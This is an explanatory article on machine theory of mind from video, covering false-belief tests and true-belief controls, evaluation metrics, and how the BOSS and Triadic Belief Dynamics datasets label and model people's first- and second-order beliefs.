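# Machine theory of mind from video: how AI systems infer people's beliefs, and what the benchmarks measure

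## What does it mean to infer a belief from video, and how is the ability tested?

Machine theory of mind from video is an area of artificial intelligence research in which a system predicts what each person in a recording believes. It infers these beliefs from where people look, how they stand and move, what they do and what is around them. Psychologists have studied the same ability in children and animals since the late 1970s, and many of the tests for machines are based on theirs.

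A scene from Triadic Belief Dynamics (TBD), a dataset of filmed interactions between two people, shows what the task involves. A woman takes an apple out of a backpack and puts it behind her laptop. She thinks her partner has left the room, but he is standing by the door and sees her do it. *Learning Triadic Belief Dynamics in Nonverbal Communication from Videos* (Fan, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the dataset, and *Explicit Modelling of Theory of Mind for Belief Prediction* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) describes the scene.

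| Question | Answer | Is the belief correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the apple? | Behind the laptop | (a fact, not a belief) |
| Where does she believe it is? | Behind the laptop | Yes |
| Where does he believe it is? | Behind the laptop | Yes |
| Where does she believe that he believes it is? | In the backpack | No |
| Where does he believe that she believes it is? | Behind the laptop | Yes |

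A belief about the world, such as his belief that the apple is behind the laptop, is a first-order belief. A belief about another person's belief is a second-order belief, and her belief about his belief is false. Nobody is wrong about where the apple is, so a system that inferred only where each person thinks it is would miss her mistake. If he comes back for the apple, she will expect him to open the backpack, but he will walk to the laptop.

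### Belief, goal, intention and attention

The term "theory of mind" comes from a paper on chimpanzees by Premack and Woodruff (1978), who used it for the ability to attribute mental states, such as purposes and beliefs, to oneself and others. They called this system of inferences a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because the inferences can be used to predict behaviour. Beliefs about beliefs can in principle be nested without limit, but Premack and Woodruff thought people could comfortably handle only about four steps, and Fan and colleagues cite research suggesting that people usually stop after one or two.

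Premack and Woodruff showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, four thirty-second videotapes of a human actor struggling to get at bananas. The trainer held the last five seconds on the screen, gave her two photographs and left the room. One photograph showed a solution, such as the actor stepping onto a box. Sarah chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials and made all three errors on the same problem.

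Premack and Woodruff proposed that Sarah had attributed to the actor both a purpose (he wants the bananas) and knowledge of how to get them. They also offered a simpler explanation, that Sarah might have understood the purpose and then chosen what she would have done herself, without considering what the actor knew. The same difficulty applies to video tests of belief. People are right about most of the things around them, so an observer who can see the room and recognise people's goals will often predict their behaviour without considering their beliefs. Some animals do seem to understand goals without understanding false beliefs. Reviewing thirty years of later experiments, Call and Tomasello (2008) found solid evidence that chimpanzees understand the goals, intentions, perception and knowledge of others, but no evidence that they understand false beliefs.

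In philosophy, belief is roughly the attitude we have whenever we take something to be the case, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006). It requires no reflection, so a person can believe that a mug is on the desk without thinking about the mug. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* explains that beliefs are true or false, whereas desires are satisfied or unsatisfied, because a belief is supposed to fit the world and a desire is for the world to change. Goals are like desires in this respect. Unlike a goal, an intention commits the person to a course of action. Attention is what someone is looking at or listening to at the moment. People form beliefs from what they attend to, and the beliefs remain after they look away. In the apple scene, the woman's goal is presumably to hide the apple, her intention is to put it behind the laptop,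 and her attention is on what her hands are doing. She does it now because she believes her partner has gone.

Behaviour comes from beliefs and desires together, so it is hard to infer either one from an action. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a woman searching through her purse. An onlooker guesses both that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and that she thinks it is in there. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, someone who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if she also thinks the umbrella will keep her dry and does not want to get wet. Her neighbour may have the same belief about the weather and still leave hers at home.

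Research on video narrows the problem to make it manageable. Fan and colleagues define a belief as an object together with its attributes, such as its location. This definition covers a belief about where the apple is, but excludes nearly everything else a person believes. The benchmarks therefore test only a small part of the ability Cuzzolin (2026) describes in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*. A system with that ability would learn a model of any agent in any environment, from which one could infer the agent's intentions, likely decisions, emotional state and so on.

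### The false-belief test and its control

If true beliefs are easy to guess from what is in the room, the obvious remedy is to test cases in which the belief is false. Bloom and German (2000) explain that someone who correctly predicts an action from a false belief has understood that the belief, not the state of the world, causes the action.

The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned this idea into a test for children in 1983. In their stories, a character put an object in one place and left, and the object was moved while he was away. The child then had to point to where the character would look when he returned. According to the abstract reproduced in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, none of the 3- to 4-year-olds chose the original place in both of the stories they heard, compared with 57% of the 4- to 6-year-olds and 86% of the 6- to 9-year-olds. Only about a fifth of the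 4- to 6-year-olds who answered wrongly had forgotten where the object started, so forgetting does not explain most of their errors. Wimmer and Perner then gave the character an intention, either to deceive a rival or to inform a friend. A character who is mistaken about where the object is and wants to mislead his rival will send him to where it really is. Of the children who answered the search question correctly, 85% worked this out too.

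Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified the procedure in 1985 for use with autistic children, and their version, the Sally-Anne test, became the standard one. Sally puts a toy in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and Sally returns. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists the three questions the child is then asked: where Sally will look, where the toy is now, and where it was at the start. The last two check that the child followed the story, since a child who lost track could also give a wrong answer about Sally. Bloom and German stress that the task is hard even for a child who understands that beliefs can be false.

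A false-belief test is not enough on its own, because anyone who always names the place where the object started will pass. The usual solution is to add a true-belief control, a matched case that differs only in that the character is not mistaken. In the simplest kind, Sally stays and watches Anne move the toy, so the right answer is the box. For the apple scene, the control would be a second recording in which the woman turns round and notices her partner at the door, and so believes that he knows where the apple is.

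Even that may not be enough. *Children's difficulty with true belief tasks* (Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy, 2017) discusses a rule that some psychologists attribute to children aged four to six: people who saw everything get things right, and people who missed something get things wrong. Following this rule is enough to pass the standard false-belief test and the simple control. But it gives the wrong answer when the character misses an event and is right by luck, for example because someone took the object out of its box and put it back while she was away. The table below compares four rules when the object can be in only two places.

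| Rule for answering | Object moved while she was away | Object moved while she watched | Object taken out and put back while she was away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the place where the object is | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Name the place where the object started | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Assume that anyone who missed something is wrong | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Name the place where she last saw the object | Right | Right | Right |

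Each of the three simpler rules fails in exactly one column, so ruling them all out takes all three cases. In an experiment that Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy report, 4- to 6-year-olds tended to pass the false-belief story and fail the lucky one, while 3-year-olds showed the reverse. Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy do not think this proves that the older children lack a concept of belief. They found the same failures in true-belief tasks where the simpler rule should have given the right answer, and the failures disappeared once they removed the sources of confusion, chiefly that the question seemed too trivial to ask. Failing a control can therefore be misleading too, though a machine is unlikely to fail for the same reasons as a child. Researchers disagree about whether even a full set of correct answers would show that a system has inferred a mental state.

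### What a camera can record

The entry on belief in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a common way of characterising beliefs, by their typical causes (evidence) and typical effects (actions). A camera can record some of the evidence and some of the actions, but not the belief itself.

Gaze is the closest thing to a record of the evidence a person has taken in. A system can credit the partner with a true belief about where the apple is because he watches it move. But people can look at an object without noticing it, and a long look at the backpack fits someone who believes the apple is inside about as well as someone who has begun to doubt it. A system also needs to track what people have not looked at, because it has no basis for inferring the woman's second-order belief unless it registers that she has not seen her partner at the door.

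Pose, the position of the body and limbs, limits what a person could have seen, since someone facing the wall cannot see what happens behind her. It also shows which action a person is starting. An arm reaching into a backpack suggests that the person wants something and thinks it is there. If she has already searched two drawers, we can infer much less from the reach.

Gestures differ from the other cues because people make them for an audience. A person who points at a cup usually knows where it is and wants someone else to notice it. People can also gesture to mislead. In another recording that Fan and colleagues describe, a man leaves a teddy bear on a desk and goes out, and a second man hides it in a bag. The first man returns, cannot find the bear, and spreads his hands in confusion. The second man does the same, pretending not to know where it is. A system that treated the gesture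 as a sign of ignorance would misjudge the second man. Gestures are also sparse in the dataset, with pointing in only about 5.5% of the frames.

The positions of objects show what is true and which answers are possible, but by themselves they contain no information about anyone's mind. They are still a good basis for guessing what someone believes, because most beliefs about nearby objects are correct.

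The false-belief test requires tracking who was present when something changed, which no single frame shows. The last frame of the apple scene shows an apple behind a laptop, and only the earlier frames show that it came out of the backpack and who saw it move. Presence is an imperfect guide to what someone believes, because a person in the room may be looking elsewhere and a person outside may hear about the change later. The woman's mistake is also about who was present.

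Bortoletto and colleagues sort these inputs into person-specific cues (gaze and pose) and contextual cues (the video frames and the bounding boxes, rectangles marking where each object lies in a frame). This division helps researchers examine what a system's answers depend on.

### Labels and scores

Researchers score a system by comparing its answers with belief labels, the annotations they treat as correct for each clip. Cuzzolin doubts that true information about mental states is available in any realistic setting. Fan and colleagues, whose volunteers labelled beliefs by watching the recordings, accept that perfect labels are impossible and offer theirs as a reasonable yardstick. A score therefore measures agreement with the labels, which may not match what the people in the clips believed.

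A system learns from one part of the labelled data, the training set, and researchers score it on another, the test set, so that it cannot succeed by memorising answers. Fan and colleagues used 62 of their 88 videos to train and tune the model and kept the other 26 for testing. Keeping each video entirely in one set is important because neighbouring frames are almost identical, so a system trained on one frame could otherwise be tested on a near copy of it.

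The simplest score is accuracy, the share of answers that match the labels. Accuracy is meaningful only when compared with what a system could score without looking at the video. One baseline is the chance level, the score from random guessing. Another is the majority-class guess, which gives the most common label every time and often scores much higher than chance.

Suppose a test has ten clips of a woman and a cup. In nine of them, her belief about the cup does not change, so the correct label is "null". In the tenth, she sees someone move the cup, so the correct label is "update". A program that always answers "null" scores 90% even though it misses the only update. A program that detects the update but wrongly reports one in another clip also scores 90%.

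Macro F1 separates them. For each label, precision is the share of the program's uses of the label that were correct, and recall is the share of true cases that it found. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the plain average of F1 over the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. The constant guesser has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1 on "null", which gives an F1 of 0.95. Its F1 on "update" is 0, so its macro F1 is 0.47. The second program has an F1 of 0.94 on "null" and 0.67 on "update", which gives a macro F1 of 0.80.

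Macro F1 also needs a baseline, and random guessing can be too weak a one. Fan and colleagues use four labels for changes of belief, and they report that random guessing gets a macro F1 of only about 0.10. The score is this low because about 99% of the labels for each person's own beliefs are "null", so a random guesser gets an F1 of roughly 0.40 on "null" and almost nothing on the other three labels. Answering "null" every time would get a macro F1 of about 0.25, more than double the chance level, without using the video.

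Scores like these measure how often a system is right. To help find out what its success depends on, researchers use ablation, which means removing one input or one part of the model and measuring how far the score falls. Bortoletto and colleagues compared versions of their network with and without gaze, pose and bounding boxes. If the score stays about the same without gaze, the system did not need the separate gaze measurements, though it may still have had some of the same information from the video frames, which also show which way people are facing. A large fall shows that the system was using the input, but not what it was using it for. Bounding boxes, for example, could help it work out what a person has seen, or merely narrow down the objects that the answer could be.

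## How does BOSS find out what silent collaborators believe?

*BOSS* (Duan, Yu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a dataset of recorded pairs who cooperate without talking to each other. The people in the recordings reported their own thoughts as they worked. Someone labelling the video afterward would have had to guess their beliefs from the outside, as the model does. On their project page, Duan and colleagues say the dataset is meant to make collaboration between people and robots safer in settings where nobody can speak.

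### The task

Two people stand at separate tables. One table holds contextual objects, which are things a task might involve, such as a magazine or a lemon, and the other holds tools. The experimenters give the person with the contextual objects a task, such as circling the words on the magazine's cover. She picks up the magazine and conveys the task without speaking, perhaps by drawing circles over the cover with a finger. Her partner has to work out what she needs and choose a tool. Bortoletto and colleagues explain that the right choice in this example is the marker.

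The team calls the first person the demonstrator and the second the predictor, though "chooser" would be clearer, since the models make predictions too. The chooser needs to know which tools usually go with which objects, such as a hammer with nails, regardless of who is holding them. He also needs to understand his partner, which matters most when an object goes with several tools. If scissors are also on the table, the magazine alone does not show which tool she wants, so he has to see whether she is miming circling or cutting.

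Ten pairs took part, five of friends and five of strangers. The dataset covers 15 contexts, each built around one contextual object. Most of the objects come from a standard collection of household items used in robotics research. The team filmed each interaction from three views, one from the side of the room and one from each participant's perspective. This produced 900 videos with 347,490 frames, or about 3.2 hours at 30 frames a second. The three views show the same events, so the dataset contains only a little over an hour of distinct interaction.

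Published descriptions of the dataset differ. Of the 900 videos, 300 are third-person, but ten pairs and 15 contexts make only 150 combinations, so each pair seems to have gone through each context twice. A caption on the project page counts 20 pairs, which would make sense if the partners swapped roles and the team counted each arrangement separately. Bortoletto and colleagues describe the dataset as 900 third-person videos of 10 participants, but it has 20 participants and only 300 third-person videos.

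### Labels from the participants' own words

The labelling works in four steps:

1. Both participants put on noise-cancelling headphones that play white noise, so neither can hear the other.
2. Whenever the object they have in mind changes, they say its name aloud.
3. The recording equipment captures their voices in time with the video.
4. An annotator listens to the audio and gives every frame two labels, one for each person. A label stays in force until that person names something else.

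Suppose the chooser sees his partner pick up the magazine and says "scissors", then watches her finger go round and says "marker". Every frame between the two words is labeled "scissors" for his belief, and the later frames are labeled "marker". An outside observer might have missed the first guess, especially if the chooser never reached for the scissors. The main advantage of this method is that the label comes from the one person with direct access to the thought, so it doesn't depend on an annotator's theory of what people in that position usually think.

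The same advantage makes the scores harder to interpret. If he thought of the scissors for two seconds without moving or looking at them, nothing in the video would show it, and an observer could get those frames right only by luck. Even a system that reads people as well as anyone can may therefore be unable to get a perfect score.

The labels also lag behind the thoughts because speaking takes time, and Duan and colleagues acknowledge this reaction-time problem. Picture-naming experiments show roughly how long the delay might be. According to *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, people take about 600 milliseconds on average to start naming a picture after seeing it, and over a second in some studies. *The Concise Language Paradigm (CLaP)* reports averages from 599 to 790 milliseconds, depending on the condition, in an experiment with 19 people.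 At 30 frames a second, a delay of 600 to 790 milliseconds is about 18 to 24 frames.

The BOSS paper gives the typical sequence length as about 250 frames, although dividing the total number of frames by the number of videos gives about 386. If the annotator starts the new label when the word begins, one change of mind leaves roughly 7% to 10% of a 250-frame sequence with an outdated label, and three changes leave more than a fifth. A model that detected each change immediately would be marked wrong on those frames. The comparison with picture naming is loose, however, because the participants do not have to recognise a picture first, which should make them faster, but are busy with a task, which may make them slower.

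Saying a thought aloud could also change it. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* summarises a meta-analysis of 94 "think-aloud" studies, in which people describe their thoughts while solving a problem. Performance did not change when people only voiced their thoughts, but it improved when they also had to explain them. BOSS participants only name objects, which is closer to voicing thoughts than to explaining them. The effect may depend on the task, though, and probably few of the tasks studied resembled a silent guessing game with a partner. In BOSS, having to name an object might make a chooser settle on a guess that he would otherwise have left open.

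People can also report only what they are attending to, a limitation that *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It* discusses for doctors who diagnose aloud. The demonstrator presumably believes that her partner can see the magazine, and the chooser believes that markers leave marks on paper, but neither would think to mention it. The spoken labels therefore cover what someone is thinking about at the moment but miss the background beliefs that make sense of it.

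BOSS loses the most information by reducing each report to the name of an object. Unlike a belief in TBD, a BOSS label has no attributes such as a location. It also doesn't record whether the chooser was nearly certain of the marker or only slightly preferred it to the scissors, and he cannot report that he has ruled something out.

Spoken reports can capture more than an object's name. In *Investigating Theory of Mind Capabilities in Multimodal Large Language Models*, van Groenestijn, Raman and Kober (2024) also had people think aloud, while moving objects around a simulated house. They represent each change of belief with four pieces of information: the object, its location, a time, and whether the belief is negative. For example, a participant might believe that the tomato soup can is in the laundry room at 15 seconds. A negative belief might be that the cracker box is not on the kitchen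 stove. This format can express a mistake about where something is, which a name alone cannot. In half of the rounds, participants came back to look for objects that were no longer where they had left them, so they had real mistakes to report.

The headphones limit which interactions researchers can study. People cannot narrate their private thoughts while talking to each other, so the method suits silent tasks best. A newer dataset, *CoMind* (Gavryushin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), captures more natural behaviour but does not include participants' reports of their beliefs. It contains 41 hours of pairs cooking together in real kitchens and talking freely. Annotators mark which object both people are attending to, which cue led one of them to act, and who hands what to whom. In one task, a model has to predict a handover before anyone starts to reach. The prediction is easy to check because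 the handover takes place on camera, but a model might make it from the usual order of steps in cooking, without working out what either person has in mind.

### What does a BOSS label denote?

Duan and colleagues call all the labels beliefs, but the same word can stand for different mental states depending on who says it. The table compares the mental states of people in the two roles with Sally's belief in the Sally-Anne test.

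| Person | What the person has in mind | When it is mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator, saying "marker" | I want my partner to choose the marker | It cannot be false, though her partner may not do it |
| Chooser, saying "marker" | My partner wants me to choose the marker | She wants a different tool |
| Sally | The toy is in the basket | Anne has moved the toy |

The demonstrator's label is closer to an intention than to a belief. She may also believe, perhaps wrongly, that the marker is the right tool for the task, but a model mostly has to work out what she is trying to get her partner to do. Her label may not name the tool, because the possible labels include the contextual objects. When she says "magazine", she may mean the object she is about to show him.

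The chooser's label records what he believes another person intends. A model that predicted the label by following his reasoning would be inferring what one person thinks another wants, which is a demanding kind of theory of mind. But a model that had learned only that magazines go with markers could also correctly answer "marker".

Frames in which the chooser is wrong are more informative. Some sequences in BOSS include a wrong first pick, and a system that always names the correct tool will fail on these. It would fail false-belief tests for the same reason, but the mistake in those tests has a different source. Sally is wrong because she missed an event, so an observer who tracked what she saw can work out exactly what she thinks. The chooser in BOSS saw everything but misread a gesture. An observer can't work out which wrong tool he settled on from what he could see, and has to rely on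 signs such as where he looks or what he reaches for.

Mao and colleagues list BOSS among datasets for belief reasoning, alongside tests in which a character has a false belief because he saw only part of what happened. BOSS fits the list because its labels describe what people think, but its task does not involve moving objects while someone is away, and it has no true-belief controls. A score on BOSS therefore cannot show whether a model can infer that people who miss a change will hold outdated beliefs.

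Most of the same researchers later changed their terminology slightly in a short workshop paper, *Read My Mind* (Duan, Yu and colleagues, 2023). Its title still refers to belief prediction, but the abstract describes a dataset "for intent prediction based on object-context relations". "Intent" fits the demonstrator's labels better. The data are unchanged, with the same ten pairs, 15 contexts, 900 videos and number of frames, and the same method of spoken labelling. The paper reports no new model results.

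### What the models receive

A model tested on BOSS has to predict both people's labels in each frame. Besides the video, the dataset includes measurements that other software extracted from it, data from hand sensors, and a table of which objects go together.

| Input | Where it comes from | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze | Gaze360, a program that estimates gaze from images | The direction in which each person is looking, in three dimensions |
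| Pose | OpenPose, a program that finds people's joints | The positions of the body and limbs |
| Objects | Detecto, an object detector that the team trained further on frames it had annotated itself | A box around each object |
| Hand gestures | Two Leap Motion sensors | The movements of the hands |
| Object-context matrix | Counts from the training set | Which objects tend to go with which contexts |

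A program estimates the gaze data from pictures, so its errors carry over into the input. Gavryushin and colleagues instead had their cooks wear eye-tracking glasses calibrated for each participant. In BOSS, the tools stand together on one table, so an estimate that is off by several degrees could point to the tool next to the one the chooser is considering.

The team also blurred the participants' faces in the released video to protect their privacy. Other researchers therefore cannot run a better gaze program on the faces, which is why Bortoletto and colleagues gave up on correcting the gaze data. A model working from the frames also cannot see facial expressions, such as a frown when the partner reaches for the wrong tool. But the blurring usefully hides the participants' mouths. They say the labels aloud on camera, so a model might otherwise learn to read the answers from their lips.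 The soundtrack also contains the answers, so anyone testing a newer model that accepts sound as well as video has to remove the audio first.

Errors in the object boxes were easier to fix because the objects are still visible. Bortoletto and colleagues found the original boxes highly inaccurate and produced new ones with the object detector YOLOv5. Results from before and after this correction are not directly comparable, even on the same recordings.

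The object-context matrix summarises which objects went with which contexts in the training recordings. Unlike the other inputs, it contains nothing about the two people in the clip. If most pairs in the training set chose a marker when the context was a magazine, a model with the matrix has good grounds for guessing "marker" in a new magazine clip before anyone has moved. The team treats this as useful background knowledge, and people use such knowledge too. But it can also let a model answer accurately without using gaze, pose or gesture.

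### The 2022 baselines

Duan and colleagues tested four neural networks as simple baselines for later work to beat. All four use ResNet34, a standard image-recognition network, to turn each video frame into a list of numbers. Small additional layers do the same for the other inputs, and each network joins the results. Two output layers, one for each person, then choose among the possible labels.

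The four networks differ in how they handle time. The plain version processes each frame separately. Two others use recurrent layers (GRU and LSTM), which carry information forward from frame to frame. The fourth uses a filter that slides along the sequence and combines neighbouring frames. Memory should help because, when the chooser stands still, the label is often the same as when he last reached for something.

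The best result was an accuracy of 24.23%, compared with 3.70% for random guessing. The random-guessing figure is one in 27, the number of possible labels, so the score counts each person's label separately. If a frame counted as correct only when both labels were right, random guessing would succeed about once in 729 attempts. The paper names 15 contextual objects and 11 tools, which account for 26 of the 27 labels. The remaining one may be for moments when a person has nothing in mind yet.

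The best network was therefore about six and a half times as accurate as chance, but chance is a weak baseline. A program that had learned only that the chooser picks from the 11 tools could get about 9% of his labels right by guessing among them at random, provided he names only tools. A program that had also learned which tools go with a lemon or a magazine would do better, again without observing anyone's behaviour.

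However, these networks could do better than 24.23% with more training. The team trained them for only five epochs, or passes through the training data. When Bortoletto and colleagues trained the same four designs for 300 epochs, all four beat the original best result, and their own network, MToMnet, reached about 73%.

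## How does Triadic Belief Dynamics label beliefs about beliefs?

A BOSS label cannot represent the mistake in the apple scene, where the woman was wrong about what her partner knew. TBD, published a year before BOSS, has separate labels for what each person believes and for what each thinks the other believes. However, outside observers inferred these labels from the video, and nobody asked the people in the recordings what they were thinking.

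### The recordings

Fan and colleagues recorded 12 people in seven indoor scenarios. Their 88 videos contain 109,331 frames and last about 73 minutes, an average of about 50 seconds each. Azure Kinect sensors, which measure depth as well as colour, filmed the room. The participants also wore glasses that filmed what was in front of them, and one of the two pairs had an eye tracker to record where its wearer was looking. Both pairs looked much like ordinary glasses, which helped people behave naturally.

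The participants had no detailed script. The team told them only the task and the kinds of nonverbal communication they could use. An earlier dataset by Fan and other researchers used clips from films and television, but people's beliefs seldom changed in those clips. In TBD, 40 of the 88 videos contain first-order false beliefs and 13 contain second-order ones.

When such situations are arranged, participants may act out beliefs they don't hold. If the woman in the apple scene knew that the recording was about hiding things from a partner, she may have been pretending to think he had left, and the labels would then describe her character's beliefs. Fan and colleagues do not explain how much each participant knew about the other's part.

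Anyone who wants the recordings has to request them through an online form, according to the documentation for University of Stuttgart's *TBD* code.

### Five minds, four changes and three events

Fan and colleagues treat a mind as a list of objects with their attributes, such as their locations. For two people they keep five lists, which they call the "five minds":

- **m1** and **m2**: what the first person believes, and what the second person believes.
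- **m12**: what the first person thinks the second believes.
- **m21**: what the second person thinks the first believes.
- **mc**, the common mind: what both people know and know that they share.

The common mind prevents an endless regress. When a woman and a man look at a cup and notice each other looking, she knows where it is, he knows that she knows, she knows that he knows that she knows, and so on. The model keeps one list of everything the two share openly, instead of a new list for every step. Fan and colleagues took the idea from research on "common ground", the shared understanding that people rely on when they communicate.

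The common mind can differ from the other four lists even when those four agree. Suppose two flatmates each find out where a present is hidden, and each secretly watches the other find it. Both know where it is and that the other knows, but neither realises that the other was watching, so the location is not in the common mind.

For every object, an annotator marks how each of the five lists changes:

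- **Occur**: the person becomes aware of the object at some location.
- **Update**: the person learns that an attribute of the object has changed.
- **Disappear**: the person loses track of the attribute.
- **Null**: nothing changes.

Annotators also divide each video into communication events of three kinds. In "no communication", the two people do not interact. In "attention following", one person observes what the other is attending to, but not the reverse. In "joint attention", both intend to attend to the same thing together and know they are doing so. These make up about 49%, 33% and 19% of the events.

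The kind of event strongly limits which beliefs change. The table totals every label other than "null" in Fan and colleagues' dataset statistics.

| Event | Changes in people's own beliefs (m1, m2) | Changes in estimates of the other's belief (m12, m21) | Changes in the common mind (mc) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 1,030 | 6 | 0 |
| Attention following | 935 | 449 | 0 |
| Joint attention | 701 | 624 | 204 |

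People learn about objects whether or not they are interacting, but they almost never revise their view of someone else's belief unless at least one of the two is watching the other. The common mind, almost by definition, changes only during joint attention. A system that recognises the event can therefore rule out many belief changes before it considers any particular object.

### One scene, five minds

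In the teddy bear scene, one man (the hider) moves another man's bear while the other man (the owner) is out, then pretends to him that he knows nothing about it. The table applies the definitions of the five lists to this scene to show how the lists come to differ, assuming that the two men look at the bear together at the start. Each cell gives the change to that list and where the bear is according to it.

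| Moment | Owner's belief | Hider's belief | Owner's estimate of the hider's belief | Hider's estimate of the owner's belief | Common mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bear goes on the desk while both watch | Occur: desk | Occur: desk | Occur: desk | Occur: desk | Occur: desk |
| The owner is out and the hider puts the bear in the bag | Null: desk (false) | Update: bag | Null: desk (false) | Null: desk | Null: desk |
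| The owner finds the desk empty and both spread their hands | Disappear | Null: bag | Disappear (false) | Disappear | Disappear |

In the second row, the owner's lists stay the same, but two of his beliefs become false. He still thinks the bear is on the desk and that the hider believes so too. This kind of false belief appears as a "null" label at a moment when the world has changed.

In the second row, the common mind is labeled "null" even though the men no longer agree about where the bear is. Strictly speaking, the bear's location should drop out of what they share, but the common mind in the dataset can change only during joint attention, when the men attend to something together.

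In the third row, the hider's trick works only if the owner believes that the hider does not know where the bear is. To judge whether the trick has worked, the hider needs a belief about what the owner thinks the hider believes. None of the five lists can hold this third-order belief. The common mind covers deeper levels only when both people share the information openly, which the hider avoids doing.

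The stored labels contain more than the models have to predict. The University of Stuttgart's *tbd dataloader*, which reads the label files for a later model, shows their format. For every object at every time step, each of the five minds has a code for the change and a slot for a location. A sixth entry, "mg", has the same two fields and probably records where the object really is. The models predict only the five minds' codes. Each code has four possible values, so there are 1,024 combinations. A system can therefore correctly predict "update" for the hider without working out that he now believes the bear is in the bag.

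### Labels from the outside

Seven volunteers made the first annotations after a short tutorial, and at least one expert checked them. The volunteers drew boxes around heads and objects, and marked pointing gestures, segments, communication events and belief changes. They had synchronised views of the room and from both people's perspectives, so they could check whether an object had ever been in front of a person. They could also see whether the person wearing the eye tracker had looked at it, but they had weaker evidence about the other person's attention.

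In BOSS, by contrast, participants named aloud the item they had in mind, as Duan and colleagues describe. Outside annotators do not interrupt the interaction or have to wait for a participant to speak. They can also label beliefs that people would not think to mention, such as the owner's belief, while he is out of the room, that the bear is still on the desk.

It is especially awkward to ask people about second-order beliefs during an interaction, because asking the woman whether her partner knows about the apple might make her check. However, Cuzzolin describes a dataset called MindCraft that captures the beliefs of pairs working together in the video game Minecraft, both about the world and about each other, as they play.

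Outside labels are limited to what an observer would infer. Suppose the man at the door sees the woman put something behind her laptop but does not realise it is the apple. An annotator who sees him watching her hands will probably mark an update. A model that somehow recognised that he had not identified the apple would be marked wrong. Unlike in BOSS, a model could in principle match every label and still be wrong about what the people believed.

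The annotators may also have relied on simple rules, such as marking an update whenever an object moves in front of someone who is facing it. A model could learn the same rules from the labels. The model would still be useful if the rules are usually right, but it would fail in the same unusual cases as the annotators.

Fan and colleagues accept that their labels are imperfect but point out that older tasks, such as recognising activities in video, are ambiguous too. Researchers usually assess this problem by having two people label the same videos independently and measuring how often they agree. Neither the main paper nor *Supplementary Material for Learning Triadic Belief Dynamics in Nonverbal Communication from Videos* reports a measure of agreement. The expert's check is a weaker safeguard, because in doubtful cases a reviewer may accept an existing label that they would not have chosen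 themselves.

A raw percentage of agreement would not have shown whether annotators agreed on the changes. Suppose two annotators each mark a change in one frame out of 100, but choose different frames. They agree on 98% of the frames because both left those frames as "null", even though they agree on none of the changes. Cohen's kappa, a common measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance, would be about zero. Without a figure like this, nobody can tell what score a careful human would get on TBD, or how far short of it a model falls.

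### From detections to belief changes

Fan and colleagues built their model around the idea that communication events cause belief changes. It organises a video into six levels, with the whole video at the top, followed by belief changes, communication events, segments, single frames and, at the bottom, the people and objects in each frame. They call this structure a parse graph, by analogy with the tree diagrams that linguists draw for sentences. The model builds it from the bottom up:

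1. **Detections.** Existing software locates 26 joints on each person, estimates gaze, and finds and tracks the objects. From these, the model computes features such as the distance from a hand to an object or the angle between two people's gazes. It also draws an attention graph, which links each person to whatever that person is attending to.
2. **Segments.** A clustering method groups similar stretches of video without using any labels. One segment might show a man reaching for a bag, and the next might show him stepping away from it.
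3. **Communication events.** The model joins neighbouring segments into longer events and labels each one as no communication, attention following or joint attention.
4. **Belief changes.** Within each event, the model chooses the most probable changes in the five minds.

The third step is a search through a very large number of possible answers. Even if every segment were its own event, 20 segments with three possible labels would allow about 3.5 billion combinations. The model uses beam search, which keeps only a few promising candidates. From the beginning of the video, it proposes several possible next events for each candidate, scores the results, keeps the best ones and repeats until it reaches the end. This is fast, but it can discard an interpretation that scores poorly early on and would have been the best overall.

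To compare interpretations, Fan and colleagues use a maximum a posteriori (MAP) objective, which means choosing the most probable interpretation given the evidence:

pg* = argmax P(pg | H, O) P(H, O | I) = argmax P(H, O | pg) P(pg) P(H, O | I)

Here I is the video, H and O are the detected people and objects, and pg is a candidate parse graph. "Argmax" means the candidate that makes the expression largest. The second form comes from applying Bayes' rule and dropping a factor that is the same for every candidate. The prior, P(pg), is how plausible the candidate is before considering this video. The likelihood, P(H, O | pg), is how well the candidate fits the detections. P(H, O | I) is the confidence of those detections.

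The prior and the likelihood are both defined through energies, penalties that are low for good interpretations. Each probability is proportional to exp(−energy), so multiplying probabilities means adding energies. Once the detections are fixed, the best interpretation has the lowest total of six terms. The weights λ1 to λ9 set how much each consideration counts.

| Energy term | How the model computes it | What it rewards |
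|---|---|---|
| Prior: aggregation | λ1 × number of events ÷ length of the video | A few long events instead of many fragments |
| Prior: events | Minus the average log frequency with which events follow each other (λ2) or occur together (λ3) | Combinations of events that are common in the dataset |
| Prior: beliefs | Minus λ4 × the log probability of the belief changes, given the event | Plausible sequences, without two "occurs" in a row or an "occur" after an "update" |
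| Likelihood: composition | Average difference between successive frames of an event (λ5), minus the differences between successive events (λ6) and between simultaneous ones (λ7) | Events that are uniform inside and distinct from each other |
| Likelihood: events | Minus λ8 × the average log probability of the event labels, given the features and attention graph | Event labels that match people's movements and attention |
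| Likelihood: beliefs | Minus λ9 × the average log probability of each belief change, given the attention graph, the event and earlier changes | Belief changes that fit what people are attending to |

The logarithms heavily penalize labels to which the trained classifier gives a low probability. If the classifier gives joint attention a probability of 0.8 for some event, choosing that label adds 0.22 to the sum for the event term, before weighting. At a probability of 0.1, the same choice adds 2.30. The model might still choose joint attention if the alternative required an unusual sequence of events or broke the video into too many pieces.

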